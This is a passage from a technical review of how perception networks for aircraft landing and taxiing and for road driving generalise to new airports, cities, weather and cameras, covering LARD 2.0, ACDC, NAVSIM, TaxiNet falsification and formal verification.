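Its ODD is a cone of approach positions. The aircraft must be between 6,000 m and 280 m from the runway threshold and within 3° of the centreline. Its vertical angle, measured from a point 305 m past the threshold, must be between 1.8° and 5.2°. The cone is therefore about 630 m wide at the far end and 29 m at the near end, and the permitted bank angle shrinks from 30° to 10° between them.

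The ODD also requires clear weather, mainly because of the image sources. Bougacha and colleagues drew their scenes with three virtual globes (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS), which lay satellite pictures over a model of the terrain, and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator). Virtual globes cannot draw clouds and have little support for night scenes, so the team left out clouds and night scenes to keep the five sources comparable. LARD 2.0 therefore provides no evidence about fog or darkness, even though the flight simulators could draw them.

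Using five programs also created a labelling problem, because the same coordinates can correspond to slightly different places in each. A 3 m offset moves a runway corner by nearly 10 pixels in a picture taken from 280 m. To solve this, the team took a picture of each runway end from directly above in every program. They labelled the painted threshold stripes in 500 pictures by hand, trained a detector to find the stripes in the rest, and calculated separate corner coordinates for each program.

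### Splitting the data by airport

For each runway, the team chose 30 random positions inside the cone and rendered the view from each one in all five programs. If they had shuffled the images and put half in the training set, the test would have been far too easy. Each test image would have had up to four counterparts showing the same view of the same runway. With four, the chance that at least one was in the training set would have been 15 in 16.

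The team instead divided the airports so that no runway in the test set appears in the training set. According to the project's page, deel-ai's *LARD dataset*, they picked the training half at random. A test on about 130 unseen airports can support a much stronger claim than a test on eight. If none of the 130 caused trouble, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence that at most 2.3% of airports would.

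That figure applies only to airports like those on the list. The team started from the 300 busiest airports and dropped 40 because their satellite pictures were too poor. They also excluded runways without the usual threshold stripes. The test airports are new to the network but share these properties with the training airports, so good results are little evidence that the network would work at a small airfield with worn paint.

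Bougacha and colleagues also asked how a detector should treat runways just outside the cone. At an airport with parallel runways, the aircraft may be inside one runway's cone and slightly outside its neighbour's, with both runways clearly visible. They labelled a runway "extended ODD" if the aircraft was outside the normal limits but within twice their range. They trained one detector to find only the runways inside the ODD and another to find both kinds.

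On runways inside the ODD, the narrowly trained detector scored 0.697 and the broadly trained one 0.627. Much of this difference comes from the scoring, which counts every correct box around a borderline runway as a false alarm. The team therefore designed a more forgiving score, which counts as targets whichever borderline runways give the detector its best result. On this score, the broadly trained detector was slightly ahead, at 0.698 to 0.688. It found 7,808 of the 8,178 borderline runways, while the narrowly trained one found 4,632. Training on images from just outside the ODD made detection near its edge much more reliable, with little loss of performance inside it.

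### Five image sources compared

To compare the sources, Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven detectors with the same architecture and settings. Five used a single source each, five used all sources but one, and one used all five. They then tested every detector on every source's pictures of the unseen airports.

The detector trained on all sources had the best average score, and no detector trained on four sources beat it. Among detectors trained on a single source, the Google Earth detector did best and the X-Plane detector clearly did worst. The X-Plane detector did well on X-Plane pictures but poorly on all others, which suggests that it had learned details of how that program draws runways. The detectors trained on Bing Maps and ArcGIS, which both use flat satellite pictures, did reasonably well on each other's pictures but less well on those from Flight Simulator and Google Earth,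 which add three-dimensional buildings and other objects.

Leaving out one source usually reduced performance only slightly. The four-source detectors performed closer to the all-source detector than the single-source detectors did, even on images from sources they had not been trained on. Leaving out a source helped in one case, where the detector trained without Google Earth images beat the all-source detector on Flight Simulator images.

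These results favour diverse sources, but the all-source detector also had four to six times as many training images as each single-source detector. Conference slides by Pagetti, Bougacha and colleagues (2025), also titled *LARD 2.0*, give a breakdown by source for a slightly earlier version of the dataset, which had 115,259 images. X-Plane, the worst single source, contributed 25,550 images and Google Earth, the best, contributed 22,762, so quantity cannot explain the ranking of the single sources.

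The larger number of training images might explain part of the all-source detector's lead. Although the additional images mostly show the same runways from the same positions, and so add new renderings but few new scenes, they can also mean more training steps. A direct test would compare a detector trained on about 22,000 images spread over all five sources with one trained on the same number from Google Earth alone. The eleven detectors do not allow this comparison.

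The average score also favours the all-source detector because it was trained on every source in the test. On an aircraft, the images would come from a real camera, a source missing from the training data. The leave-one-out results are closer to that situation, but the left-out source is still a computer rendering and is often similar to another source in the training set. For example, one training set leaves out Bing Maps but still includes ArcGIS.

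### Varied pictures or realistic ones

Engineers who choose simulated training environments can aim for realism or variety. Photorealism tries to copy the real world as closely as possible, including its light and materials. Domain randomisation varies textures, lighting and surroundings widely, even implausibly, so that real photographs fall within the range of variation the network was trained on.

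For runways, randomisation might mean drawing the tarmac in dozens of colours and the grass in unnatural ones. The network could then not rely on a particular shade of grey and would have to use features that stay the same, such as the converging edges and the threshold stripes. It can still use any property the designers forget to vary as a shortcut. Photorealism keeps useful cues that randomisation destroys, but any mistake in the simulation appears in every image, and the network may learn to depend on it.

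LARD 2.0 does not show whether realism or randomisation works better. Google Earth's success as a single training source may reflect its similarity to the test sources rather than its realism. Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS all start from satellite photographs, so three of the five test sources are alike in this way, while none of the others closely resembles X-Plane. Combining the five programs has some of the effect of randomisation, because a quirk in one program's tarmac is no longer a reliable cue, although each program is designed to look realistic.

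Chigot and colleagues trained a detector only on simulated images from X-Plane, the worst single source in LARD 2.0. On real daytime photographs it matched their detector trained only on real images, scoring 59.04 points against 58.60. They suspect that pretraining on everyday photographs helped. The two projects used different detectors and training sets, so their scores are not directly comparable. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about choosing a simulator by such a ranking, because one that transfers badly to other simulators may transfer acceptably to a real camera.

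### Checking simulated images against real ones

Similarity between real and simulated images does not guarantee that a detector trained on one will work as well on the other. *Validating Synthetic Data for Perception in Autonomous Airport Navigation Tasks* (de Frutos Carro, Cerdán Villalonga and Barrientos Cruz, 2024) compares 1,645 real pictures of airport taxiing and apron scenes with the same number from Microsoft Flight Simulator. When a network turned each picture into a list of features and the results were plotted, the real and simulated pictures clustered together. Yet detectors trained on one kind lost accuracy on the other. Accuracy held up well for ground markings, aircraft and people, but was worse for upright signs and especially ground vehicles.

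Mixing the two kinds of image helped here too, and the best compromise was a training set with 80% of one kind and 20% of the other. The steady results for ground markings are encouraging for taxiing systems. But de Frutos Carro and colleagues split their images at random, and many of the real ones came from cockpit videos, so their test set may contain near-copies of training frames. Their scores are therefore weaker evidence of performance at a new airport than Chigot and colleagues' scores.

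Marian, Kang and Buddery added computer-generated images to training sets for traffic signs, pedestrians and potted plants, and found that general measures of image similarity also often fail to predict the resulting detector's accuracy. One common measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the mean and covariance of image features in two collections.

In *PASS*, a simulator for landing approaches, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish several questions that a validation might answer. A collection of simulated images can be close to a real one overall yet lack whole categories of scene. They therefore propose a measure that checks, for each stage of the approach, whether a simulated coastal airport resembles real coastal airports more than real desert, mountain or city ones. They acknowledge that this measure is not a safety threshold. Comparing the same perception system's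 performance on real and simulated images gives more direct evidence.

For landing, that comparison should also cover more than bounding boxes. Zhu and colleagues call for measuring visual errors against an independent record of the aircraft's position. Engineers use this record to calculate where each runway corner should appear, then compare that with where the network puts it. The record must come from accurate sensors, since an error in it would look like a network error. AP cannot replace this measurement because it does not give the size or direction of the resulting position error.

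### From simulated success to real flight

The score of 0.97 from LARD 2.0, at an IoU threshold of 0.50, covers many unseen airports, but every test picture is simulated. A developer who uses it to claim that a detector will find runways at new airports in clear daylight would also need to show that the detector makes about as few errors on real pictures as on simulated ones. There is little evidence of that for LARD 2.0. The slides by Pagetti and colleagues show a detector trained on all five sources running on a video of a real landing in sunny weather in Lanzarote, an airport outside the dataset, but they give no score.

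In *Vision based semantic runway segmentation from simulation with deep convolutional neural networks*, Quessy, Richardson and Hansen (2022) trained networks in a simulator, tested them on pictures from a real aircraft and described the results as state of the art. The pictures came from the same location as the simulation, so the test changed the image source but not the airport. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), which adds uncertainty estimates to runway boxes, uses the first LARD dataset's real images only for testing.

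Chigot and colleagues changed both the image source and the airport, so their simulated-only detector is the best available test. Its daytime score shows that training on simulated images can be as useful as training on a small set of real photographs. The team reports no score for the same detector on simulated images of the eight test airports, so the results do not show that testing on simulated images predicts real performance.

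Engineers could make that comparison fairly easily by recreating the 200 daytime and 200 night photographs in X-Plane, each with the same runway, position and time, and running the detector on both the photographs and the simulated images. If the scores on the two differed by 3 points by day and 25 at night, simulated scores would be a reasonable guide to real performance by day but a poor one at night.

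Fog and snow are harder because, as Chigot and colleagues note, both are difficult to photograph from real aircraft and to simulate. Engineers have a reason to investigate if a detector fails in simulated fog, but if it succeeds, they still need real foggy approaches to check whether the simulator made the task too easy.

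## Road perception across cities, weather and cameras

Cars drive through fog and snow every winter, so road researchers have labelled photographs of bad weather, which runway researchers lack. Many road researchers study semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a class such as road, person or sky. They compute each class's IoU from pixels instead of boxes, then average over all classes to get the mean IoU (mIoU). A rare class such as "rider" therefore counts as much as the road, which fills a large part of most pictures.

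Cityscapes has been the usual training set for years. It contains street images from Germany and neighbouring countries, nearly all taken by day in good weather, and its benchmark uses 19 classes.

### Weather and darkness

In a simulator, researchers can change the weather while keeping the towns, camera and label definitions fixed. Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022) did this in *SHIFT*, using the driving simulator CARLA to train networks in clear weather and test them in other conditions. The table gives the mIoU of a segmentation network and the AP of a detector, both in per cent.

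| Test condition | Segmentation (mIoU) | Detection (AP) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 83.6 | 46.9 |
| Overcast | 79.4 | 41.1 |
| Fog | 62.4 | 21.0 |
| Rain | 54.6 | 41.3 |
| Dawn or dusk | 60.8 | 37.3 |
| Night | 42.8 | 15.4 |

Both networks did worst at night. Rain lowered the segmentation network's score by 29 points but the detector's by less than 6, while fog lowered them by 21 and 26 points respectively. Perhaps reflections on wet roads cause errors in a network that has to classify every pixel, whereas fog hides distant cars altogether. A drop measured on one task does not reliably predict the drop on another, even in the same weather.

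Sun and colleagues saw a similar trend in BDD100K, a collection of real American driving images. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) report in *ACDC* that only 23 of the labelled images are foggy, so BDD100K is a weak check on segmentation in fog. They also warn of severe errors in its labels for night and bad weather.

Sakaridis and colleagues filmed in Switzerland and had 4,006 images labelled, about a thousand each for fog, night, rain and snow. Labelling took an average of 3.3 hours per image. Where these conditions hid something, the annotators looked at a picture of the same place on a clear day. Some labels therefore mark objects that nobody could recognise in the image itself, and missing them lowers a network's score.

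A network trained on Cityscapes reached an mIoU of 38.0% on these images, with an IoU of 72% for road, 43% for people and 22% for riders. Two domain adaptation methods that use unlabelled images of the new conditions, AdaptSegNet and ADVENT, lowered the mIoU to about 33%. A third, FDA, which transforms the training images to look more like the new ones, raised it to 45.7%.

Labelled images of the new conditions help far more. *LiDSeg* (2026) reports 75.07% for a network trained on synthetic weather and then fine-tuned on ACDC's labels, about what a heavier network scores when trained on those labels. Night is still the hardest condition. RefineNet, also trained with ACDC labels, scores 65.7% in fog, 65.9% in snow and 68.7% in rain, but only 55.5% at night.

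ACDC has 400 training images for each condition, so a shortage of night images cannot explain this gap of at least ten points. Darkness itself therefore probably caused part of the night-time loss that Chigot and colleagues measured in their runway detectors. *CoPT* (2025) suggests that night is harder than fog because fog changes an object's appearance fairly evenly, while lamps at night light some parts of it and leave others obscured.

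### Camera settings

In *Performance Assessment of Convolutional Neural Networks for Semantic Image Segmentation* (2019), Leipnitz, Strutz and Jokisch tested eight networks trained on Cityscapes on validation images from the same dataset, altered to imitate other cameras. They added between −50 and 50 to every colour value, multiplied the values by 0.5 to 2 to change the contrast, and shifted the saturation by up to 40.

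Saturation had the greatest effect and contrast the least. Darkening the images drastically reduced every network's performance, while brightening them had little effect except on one network. Darkening and brightening did about equal harm to the steering network that Sikar and Garcez tested. The difference probably arises because Cityscapes images are already dark, with average colour values between 72 and 83 out of 255, so subtracting 50 turns many objects black.

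Scores on the unaltered images did not predict which network would perform best on altered ones. The network TuSimple-DUC scored 83.7% on the unaltered images, against 78.7% for DeepLabv3+, but lost its lead when the alterations became strong enough.

Camera geometry matters as well as colour. In *Deep segmentation of the drivable path of a self-driving vehicle*, Bormans (2018) trained a network for the WEpod, a self-driving shuttle in the Netherlands, on images from Oxford and Germany. Converting all images to the same camera geometry raised the IoU for the drivable path by 10 percentage points. Training on the German images first and the Oxford images second, rather than the reverse, raised it by 18 points, presumably because the later dataset has more influence and the Oxford images are more like the shuttle's.

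### New cities and remembered streets

Many recent driving systems use one end-to-end network to turn sensor data into a planned path, so their scores combine errors in perception and planning. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a test of one such network, SparseDrive, trained only in Boston. Its average path error was 0.61 m in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 m in three districts of Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. The collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. Adapting the network during operation removed 10% to 36% of the increase in path error.

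The Boston score may be inflated, because the network may have been tested on streets it was trained on. SparseDrive's data come from nuScenes, whose standard training and test sets overlap geographically by about 85%, according to an earlier finding cited in *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026). The paper also measures the effect of such overlap in NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In the first version of NAVSIM, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene.

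Poh and colleagues divided the same recordings by location, which reduced the overlap to 0.2%. They trained each network once on the original division and once on the new one, then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set, although the original training set might include other drives on the same streets. NAVSIM's driving score has a maximum of 100 and penalises collisions, near misses, leaving the road and slow progress.

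| Network | Original division | Division by location |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.45 | 81.39 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.02 | 77.19 |
| DrivoR | 93.16 | 89.72 |
| Ego-MLP (no camera or lidar) | 64.34 | 62.82 |

Ego-MLP plans only from the car's own motion and cannot recognise a street, so its loss of 1.5 points roughly indicates the effect of the different mix of training scenes, apart from any memory of the streets. The other networks lost 3.4 to 6.1 points. For DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed in the same direction and 0.7 elsewhere.

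DiffusionDrive also maps its surroundings from above. When trained on the original data split, it mapped roads hidden from its sensors almost as well as visible ones (an IoU of 0.654 against 0.659), which it could do only by remembering the streets. When the data was split by location, the IoU fell to 0.480 for hidden roads and 0.538 for visible ones.

The average scores understate the safety problem. DiffusionDrive's overall average fell by 6 points, but the share of scenes in which it failed completely, scoring zero, nearly doubled from 5.4% to 10.6%. Its average on the remaining scenes fell by only 1.4 points.

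Withholding a whole city from training had a larger effect. Without Pittsburgh, DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. Löwens and colleagues had also withheld Pittsburgh, but found no drop for DrivoR and concluded that memory was an unlikely explanation for good planning. They used a different test, which re-renders part of the scenes from positions off the recorded path. Poh and colleagues did not repeat that test, so the disagreement could come from the network or from the re-rendering.

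### Large pretrained networks on the road

The survey *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) attributes significant progress on unseen road scenes to large pretrained networks. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) describes a typical recent system, which combines CLIP with DINOv2, a network pretrained on images without labels. The images used to pretrain CLIP and DINOv2 may include many foggy and dark streets, so a good score on ACDC is weak evidence that the system can handle weather absent from its training.

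Pretraining seems to help more with recognising a scene than with deciding how to drive through it. *ScenePilot-4K* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a pretrained model that handles images and text, on 200,000 samples from Chinese roads, then tested it on 100,000 samples each from Europe, Japan and Korea, the United States, and other countries. The model's scene understanding transferred best. Its spatial estimates were more sensitive to regional differences in road layout, and its motion planning degraded most.

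### Simulated and generated driving scenes

Developers now have several ways to make artificial driving scenes. Simulators such as CARLA build a town from three-dimensional models. Other programs reconstruct a recorded drive in three dimensions, so a tester can see what the camera would have shown if the car had taken a slightly different path. According to Poh and colleagues, this reconstruction takes one to two hours per scene. Driving world models, the newest approach, are networks that generate video from a description of the road layout and traffic.

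The choice of simulated training data can greatly affect how well a detector works on real images. *RealDriveSim* (2025) compares detectors trained on four simulated datasets and tested on real Cityscapes images. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, their AP was 9.9, 14.9, 44.1 and 48.6. The two lowest scores include zeros for riders and trains, which may mean that the labels differ or that examples are missing. Leaving out both classes raises those scores only to 13.2 and 19.8, so most of the gap has another cause.

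Simulated weather can also mislead developers about which training method is better. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) found that training on a mixture of fog densities gave comparable results in synthetic fog with 25% less data. In real fog, the mixture did slightly worse than a single density, and neither convincingly beat detectors trained in clear weather.

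*The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) compared detectors trained to find pallets in a warehouse using up to 160 real images, up to 500 simulated ones, or both. On ordinary test images, detectors trained only on simulated images did far worse than those trained on real ones. At best, they beat a detector trained on a tenth of the real images. Adding simulated images to real ones gave the best results on both ordinary and unfamiliar test images.

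*Drive&Gen* (2025) compares two versions of a planning network, each trained for 40,000 steps. One was trained only on real videos. The other was trained for 20,000 steps on a million generated videos and then for 20,000 on real ones. The second version predicted the car's path significantly better in rain, and also at night for predictions 3 or 5 seconds ahead.

*Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) points out that researchers often train a network on generated data and then on real data, which gives it twice as many training passes as the real-only version. Any improvement might therefore come from the additional training. The paper still reports gains when both versions get the same amount of training, from generated samples amounting to less than 2% of the data. *Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training on Real and Synthetic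 Data* (2025) raises similar objections to earlier comparisons, some of which ignored differences in dataset size or in how often each class occurred.

### How to read a shift study

When a network's score falls in a new environment, the training images are only one possible cause. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) provides examples, although its detectors use lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, instead of a camera. A detector trained on KITTI, which was recorded around Karlsruhe, scored 82.5 AP on nearby, fully visible cars in KITTI but 13.3 on nuScenes.

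Even a detector trained on nuScenes reached only 38.1 on that dataset, possibly because the nuScenes scanner has half as many beams as KITTI's. About 44 of the 69 points therefore reflect a harder test, and about 25 come from training in a different environment.

Object sizes may also differ between countries. On Waymo's American recordings, a detector trained on KITTI's German recordings scored 11.9, while one trained on Waymo data scored 85.3. When Wang and colleagues gave each car the KITTI detector had found its true length, width and height, without changing the box's position or direction, the score rose to 77.1. The detector had found the American cars but drawn German-sized boxes around them. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was about 5 m long, and the best-selling car in Germany about 4 m. If a box is 20% too short, 10% too narrow and 10% too low, its overlap with the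 true box (IoU) is at most 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65. The test required 0.7, so such a car would count as missed.

That correction used the true sizes of the test cars, which a developer would not know once the detector was in service. When the team instead rescaled the cars in the training data to the average American size, the detector scored 53.3. Fine-tuning on ten labelled scenes from the new environment raised the score to 70.9.

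A change in what the labels mean can have a similar effect. Nair, Tokas and colleagues (2024), in *Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation*, tested networks trained on Cityscapes on street images from six continents. One network's IoU for cars was 0.75 in Europe and 0.71 in Africa, but its IoU for buses was 0.43 in Europe and only 0.17 in Africa. Many African buses are minibuses, which look like European vans and large cars. When the team scored cars, buses and trucks as a single class, the IoU for buses was 0.54 in Europe and 0.52 in Africa. The network had located the minibuses reasonably well but misclassified them, which matters less to a car that only needs to avoid them. The African sample had only 80 buses, and another network in the study did better on African buses than on European ones.

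Finally, the pictures may differ for reasons unrelated to the condition under study. The score of 38.0% on ACDC may reflect more than bad weather and darkness, because Sakaridis and colleagues also filmed in another country with a different camera, which they mounted in front of the windscreen at night and behind it in fog, rain and snow. Bormans's gain of 10 points shows that camera geometry alone can have a large effect. Sakaridis's team also drove the same routes in clear weather, so labelling those pictures and testing the same network on them would show how much of the loss is due to the conditions.

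### Where runway and road evidence agree

Road and runway networks trained on daytime images both lose much of their accuracy at night. Both also do better when trained on a mix of simulated and real images. Training on simulated images alone has less consistent results. It worked as well as training on a small set of real photographs for runways by day, but it could not replace real data in the pallet experiment and gave no convincing advantage in real fog.

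*BMD-45* (2026) tested vehicle detectors on pictures from fixed traffic cameras in Bengaluru. The best detector trained on other Indian traffic-camera pictures scored 0.39, while one trained on pictures taken from moving cars in India scored 0.46. The researchers attribute the lower score to a small training set with few viewpoints, even though its pictures came from the same type of camera as the test pictures.

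Runway results are weak evidence about the other difficulties of driving. Runways do not move, and those in LARD 2.0 all have the usual threshold stripes, whereas road users move, come in many more shapes and react to one another. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) notes that cities also differ in traffic rules and in how drivers interact. A network could therefore recognise every object in a new city and still plan badly.

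Airports have some of this variety away from the runway. When de Frutos Carro and colleagues moved detectors between real and simulated airport scenes, detection of ground markings transferred well and detection of ground vehicles transferred worst. Road results are therefore more relevant to an aircraft that must avoid vehicles on the apron than to one that only follows a centreline.

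## Searching for failing conditions and retraining on them

In the runway and road experiments, researchers chose test conditions such as night or an unfamiliar city in advance. Developers can also use falsification, in which software varies many conditions at once and searches for combinations that make the vehicle fail. In 2020, Fremont and colleagues applied falsification to Boeing's taxiing network, TaxiNet, looked for the causes of the failures and retrained the network. Although TaxiNet was a simple prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy, the study is useful because the team changed the training conditions while keeping the number of training images the same.

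### Describing the test conditions

Boeing gave the network to researchers at Berkeley without telling them which images it was trained on, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps. They learned the training details after drawing their first conclusions. They then trained their own copy and repeated the experiments on it, and the published figures are for that copy.

The researchers described the test conditions in Scenic, a programming language in which a quantity can have a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. Each time the program runs, it samples one set of conditions. For TaxiNet, these were the aircraft's position along and across the runway, its heading, cloud, rain and time of day. Two thirds of the samples had no rain. X-Plane then set up the scene and rendered the camera images while TaxiNet steered the aircraft for 30 seconds.

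Some runs began up to 8 m from the centreline, so the rule gave the aircraft 10 seconds to come within 1.5 m of it, after which it had to stay there. VerifAI, the software that controlled the tests, also calculated a score for each run. For this rule, the score works out as

score = 1.5 − largest distance from the centreline after the first 10 seconds

with both distances in metres. A run that strays by at most 0.9 m scores 0.6 and passes, while one that strays by 4 m scores −2.5 and fails. Because the score separates a narrow pass from a comfortable one, a search algorithm can use it to move towards conditions in which the aircraft nearly fails.

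### What went wrong, and when

Random sampling was enough to find failures. TaxiNet met the rule in only 55.2% of about 4,000 runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%. These rates depend on the Scenic program, which starts many runs far from the centreline or at a steep angle to it, so they are not estimates of how often the aircraft would fail in ordinary taxiing.

The researchers plotted the scores against each parameter. TaxiNet did well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, which they attributed to dim light. It performed about equally well along most of the runway, but typically strayed more than 30 m from the centreline when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along, where another runway crosses and hides the markings.

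The effect of cloud depended on the time of day. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did better under the clouds. The researchers suspected that the aircraft's shadow, which is sharp only on clear afternoons, caused the poor results at those times. Brightness could not explain them, because TaxiNet did very well at noon, the brightest time.

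To test this, they fixed the aircraft's starting position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, then repeated the runs with shadows switched off in X-Plane. The scores fluctuated strongly in the afternoon with shadows on, and the fluctuations disappeared when shadows were off, which is good evidence that the shadow caused them. The explanations for the early morning and the intersection are plausible, but they report no comparable experiment for either. They also superimposed tyre marks on the runway and ruled these out as a cause because their effect was negligible.

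### Finding the faulty component

When the aircraft strays, either the network or the steering controller could be at fault. To find out which, the researchers reran the failing cases with the true CTE and heading error in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the rule every time, so the network's errors had caused all the failures. The reruns also confirmed that the aircraft could recover from all of those starting positions.

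A different controller might have coped better with the same perception errors. One way to investigate this is to replace correct perception with deliberate errors. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) does this for cars, feeding six kinds of false perception into a driving simulator to measure how the rest of the vehicle responds.

Failures found in a simulator also need checking against real images. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, compared real driving scenes with simulated copies. Neither similar appearance nor matching outputs reliably showed that the network used the same evidence in both. TaxiNet might therefore react to the shadows that X-Plane draws but not to real ones, or the reverse. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026),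 which simulates misleading road scenes, found that average lane-detection scores fell by only 2–5% between simulated and real data, but an average does not show whether a particular failure carries over.

### Retraining with the same number of images

Fremont and colleagues used the Scenic program to generate new training images, taking one image from each set of conditions. They kept the training settings and the sizes of the training and validation sets unchanged.

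One new version used random draws, and another used the Halton method, which spreads points more evenly. If the day is divided into eight equal parts, eight random times miss between two and three of them on average, whereas the first eight Halton points cover all eight. For a specialised version, the researchers took half the images from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 m, which contains the intersection, and 35% from the first 400 m, where the network also performed poorly.

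| Version | Met the rule | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random draws | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton draws | 83% | 0.6% |
| Specialised | 86% | 0.5% |

The rise from 55% to 82% is strong evidence that the choice of training conditions matters in itself, because the number of images stayed the same, whereas in the runway-detection experiments the more varied training sets were also larger. Performance also became consistent throughout the day and for each type of cloud.

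With about 4,000 runs per version, the difference between 82% and 83% could easily be chance. The difference between 3.9% and 0.6%, or roughly 156 runs against 24, is too large for that. It suggests that the even coverage prevented some of the worst failures, although the team would have to train several networks of each kind to rule out luck in training.

Despite its higher total, the specialised version did worse than the other two retrained versions outside the stretches it emphasised. Only 10% of its images came from the stretch between 400 and 1,200 m, down from 40%. Near the intersection it rarely left the runway but still typically strayed by several metres. The researchers acknowledge that a failure rate of 14% is far too high for a safety-critical system.

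The same Scenic program produced both the new training images and the tests. The retrained networks' scores therefore measure performance in a known environment (one runway in one simulator) and provide no evidence about performance at another airport. A search over six parameters also cannot find a failure that depends on a seventh, such as the date. Peleska and colleagues instead choose tests by grouping images according to the network's internal calculations, so that the tests cover its neurons thoroughly.

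### Why adding the hard cases backfired

The team also took the version trained on random draws, added 20% more images to its training and validation sets, and trained it further. The share of runs that met the rule rose from 82% to 85% when the added images were general, but fell to 73% when they came only from the intersection.

In a third experiment, a search algorithm called cross-entropy sampling chose the new images. It runs a batch of tests, selects the worst results, makes similar conditions more likely in the next batch and repeats. After about 1,200 runs, it had put 79% of the probability on starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 m and 16% on those between 1,200 and 1,400 m. Adding images from this distribution left the result at 82%.

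Fremont and colleagues do not explain the fall to 73%. The new images came from the stretch between 1,350 and 1,550 m, a tenth of the tested runway. Unless the network got worse there, it must have lost at least 10 percentage points on the rest of the runway to bring the total down by 9. The same filters process every image, so adjusting their weights to an intersection with hidden markings can worsen estimates where the markings are visible.

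The proportion of intersection images cannot be the whole explanation. Adding them raised that stretch's share of the training set from 10% to 25%:

(0.10 + 0.20) / 1.20 = 0.25

About 25% of the specialised set's images also came from the intersection, because half the set came from a stretch twice as long, yet the specialised network scored highest. That network learned from all its images together from the start, and the team used the general validation set to guide its training. The other network had already finished training once, and the team also added intersection images to its validation set. This change may have led the team to keep a version that did well at the intersection and badly elsewhere. An unlucky training run could also have contributed. Repeating the experiment with the general validation set would help to separate these explanations.

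The results support choosing training conditions that cover the whole ODD evenly before concentrating on known failures. A developer who then adds images of a failing condition should keep a validation set that represents the intended use and retest the network in every condition. If the team had tested the network only at the intersection, they could have missed that it performed worse elsewhere after retraining.

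### Proving that small changes cannot alter the output

If a search finds no failures, a longer search might still find one. Engineers can use formal verification to try to prove that no failure exists within a stated set of inputs. They specify a network, a set P of allowed inputs and a set Q of unwanted outputs. A program called a verifier looks for an input in P that produces an output in Q. It returns such an input as a counterexample, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

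A verifier can do this without trying every input by calculating with ranges. Suppose a unit subtracts one pixel from another and replaces negative results with zero. If both pixels lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the unit's output lies between 0 and 0.2. The verifier carries such ranges through the network to the final output. They are often wider than necessary because they ignore how the values depend on each other. If the final range is too wide to be conclusive, the verifier splits the problem, for example into one case where the difference is negative and another where it is positive, and calculates each separately. The number of cases can double with every split, so large networks are difficult to verify.

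Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, applied the verifier Marabou to a prototype network from Airbus. The network has about 8,000 units and sorts 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images, taken from videos of real taxiing, into aircraft, vehicle, person or no object. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%), and the team then checked whether small changes to those 1,145 images could change its answer.

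They defined three kinds of change, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Noise of size ε can change each pixel independently by up to ε. A brightness change adds the same number b, of at most a chosen size, to every pixel. A contrast change multiplies each pixel's difference from a fixed grey value μ by a factor c:

new pixel = μ + c (old pixel − μ)

A contrast change of size 0.1 allows any c between 0.9 and 1.1. The percentages for noise and brightness are for the 1,097 images whose analysis finished within the overall time limit, and those for contrast are for all 1,145.

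| Change | Size | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.05 | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| Noise | 0.1 | 1% | 76% | 23% |
| Brightness | 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Brightness | 0.5 | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Contrast | 0.1 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Contrast | 0.5 | 73% | 27% | 0% |

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast. This follows partly from the definitions. Adding 0.1 to every pixel is one of the changes that noise of size 0.1 allows, so a network can never do worse on brightness than on noise of the same size. They find the result somewhat reassuring, because brightness and contrast outdoors are hard to predict. But the brightness proof does not cover dusk, when light falls unevenly across the picture, or shadows that darken only part of it.

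### Why these proofs do not reach a new environment

Each proof guarantees that the network's classification of one known image stays the same under the permitted changes. That classification is correct only because the team started with correctly classified images. None of the proofs applies to a picture of a vehicle in fog, because such a picture is not a slightly altered version of a clear one.

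Allowing larger changes does not solve the problem. If no pixel in a picture of an aircraft differs by more than 0.4 from the matching pixel in a picture of a vehicle, then with noise of size 0.2, the image halfway between them counts as a permitted version of both. No network can classify that image as both an aircraft and a vehicle, so none can be safe for both pictures. A set of permitted images large enough to include fog would also include many meaningless images and pictures of other objects.

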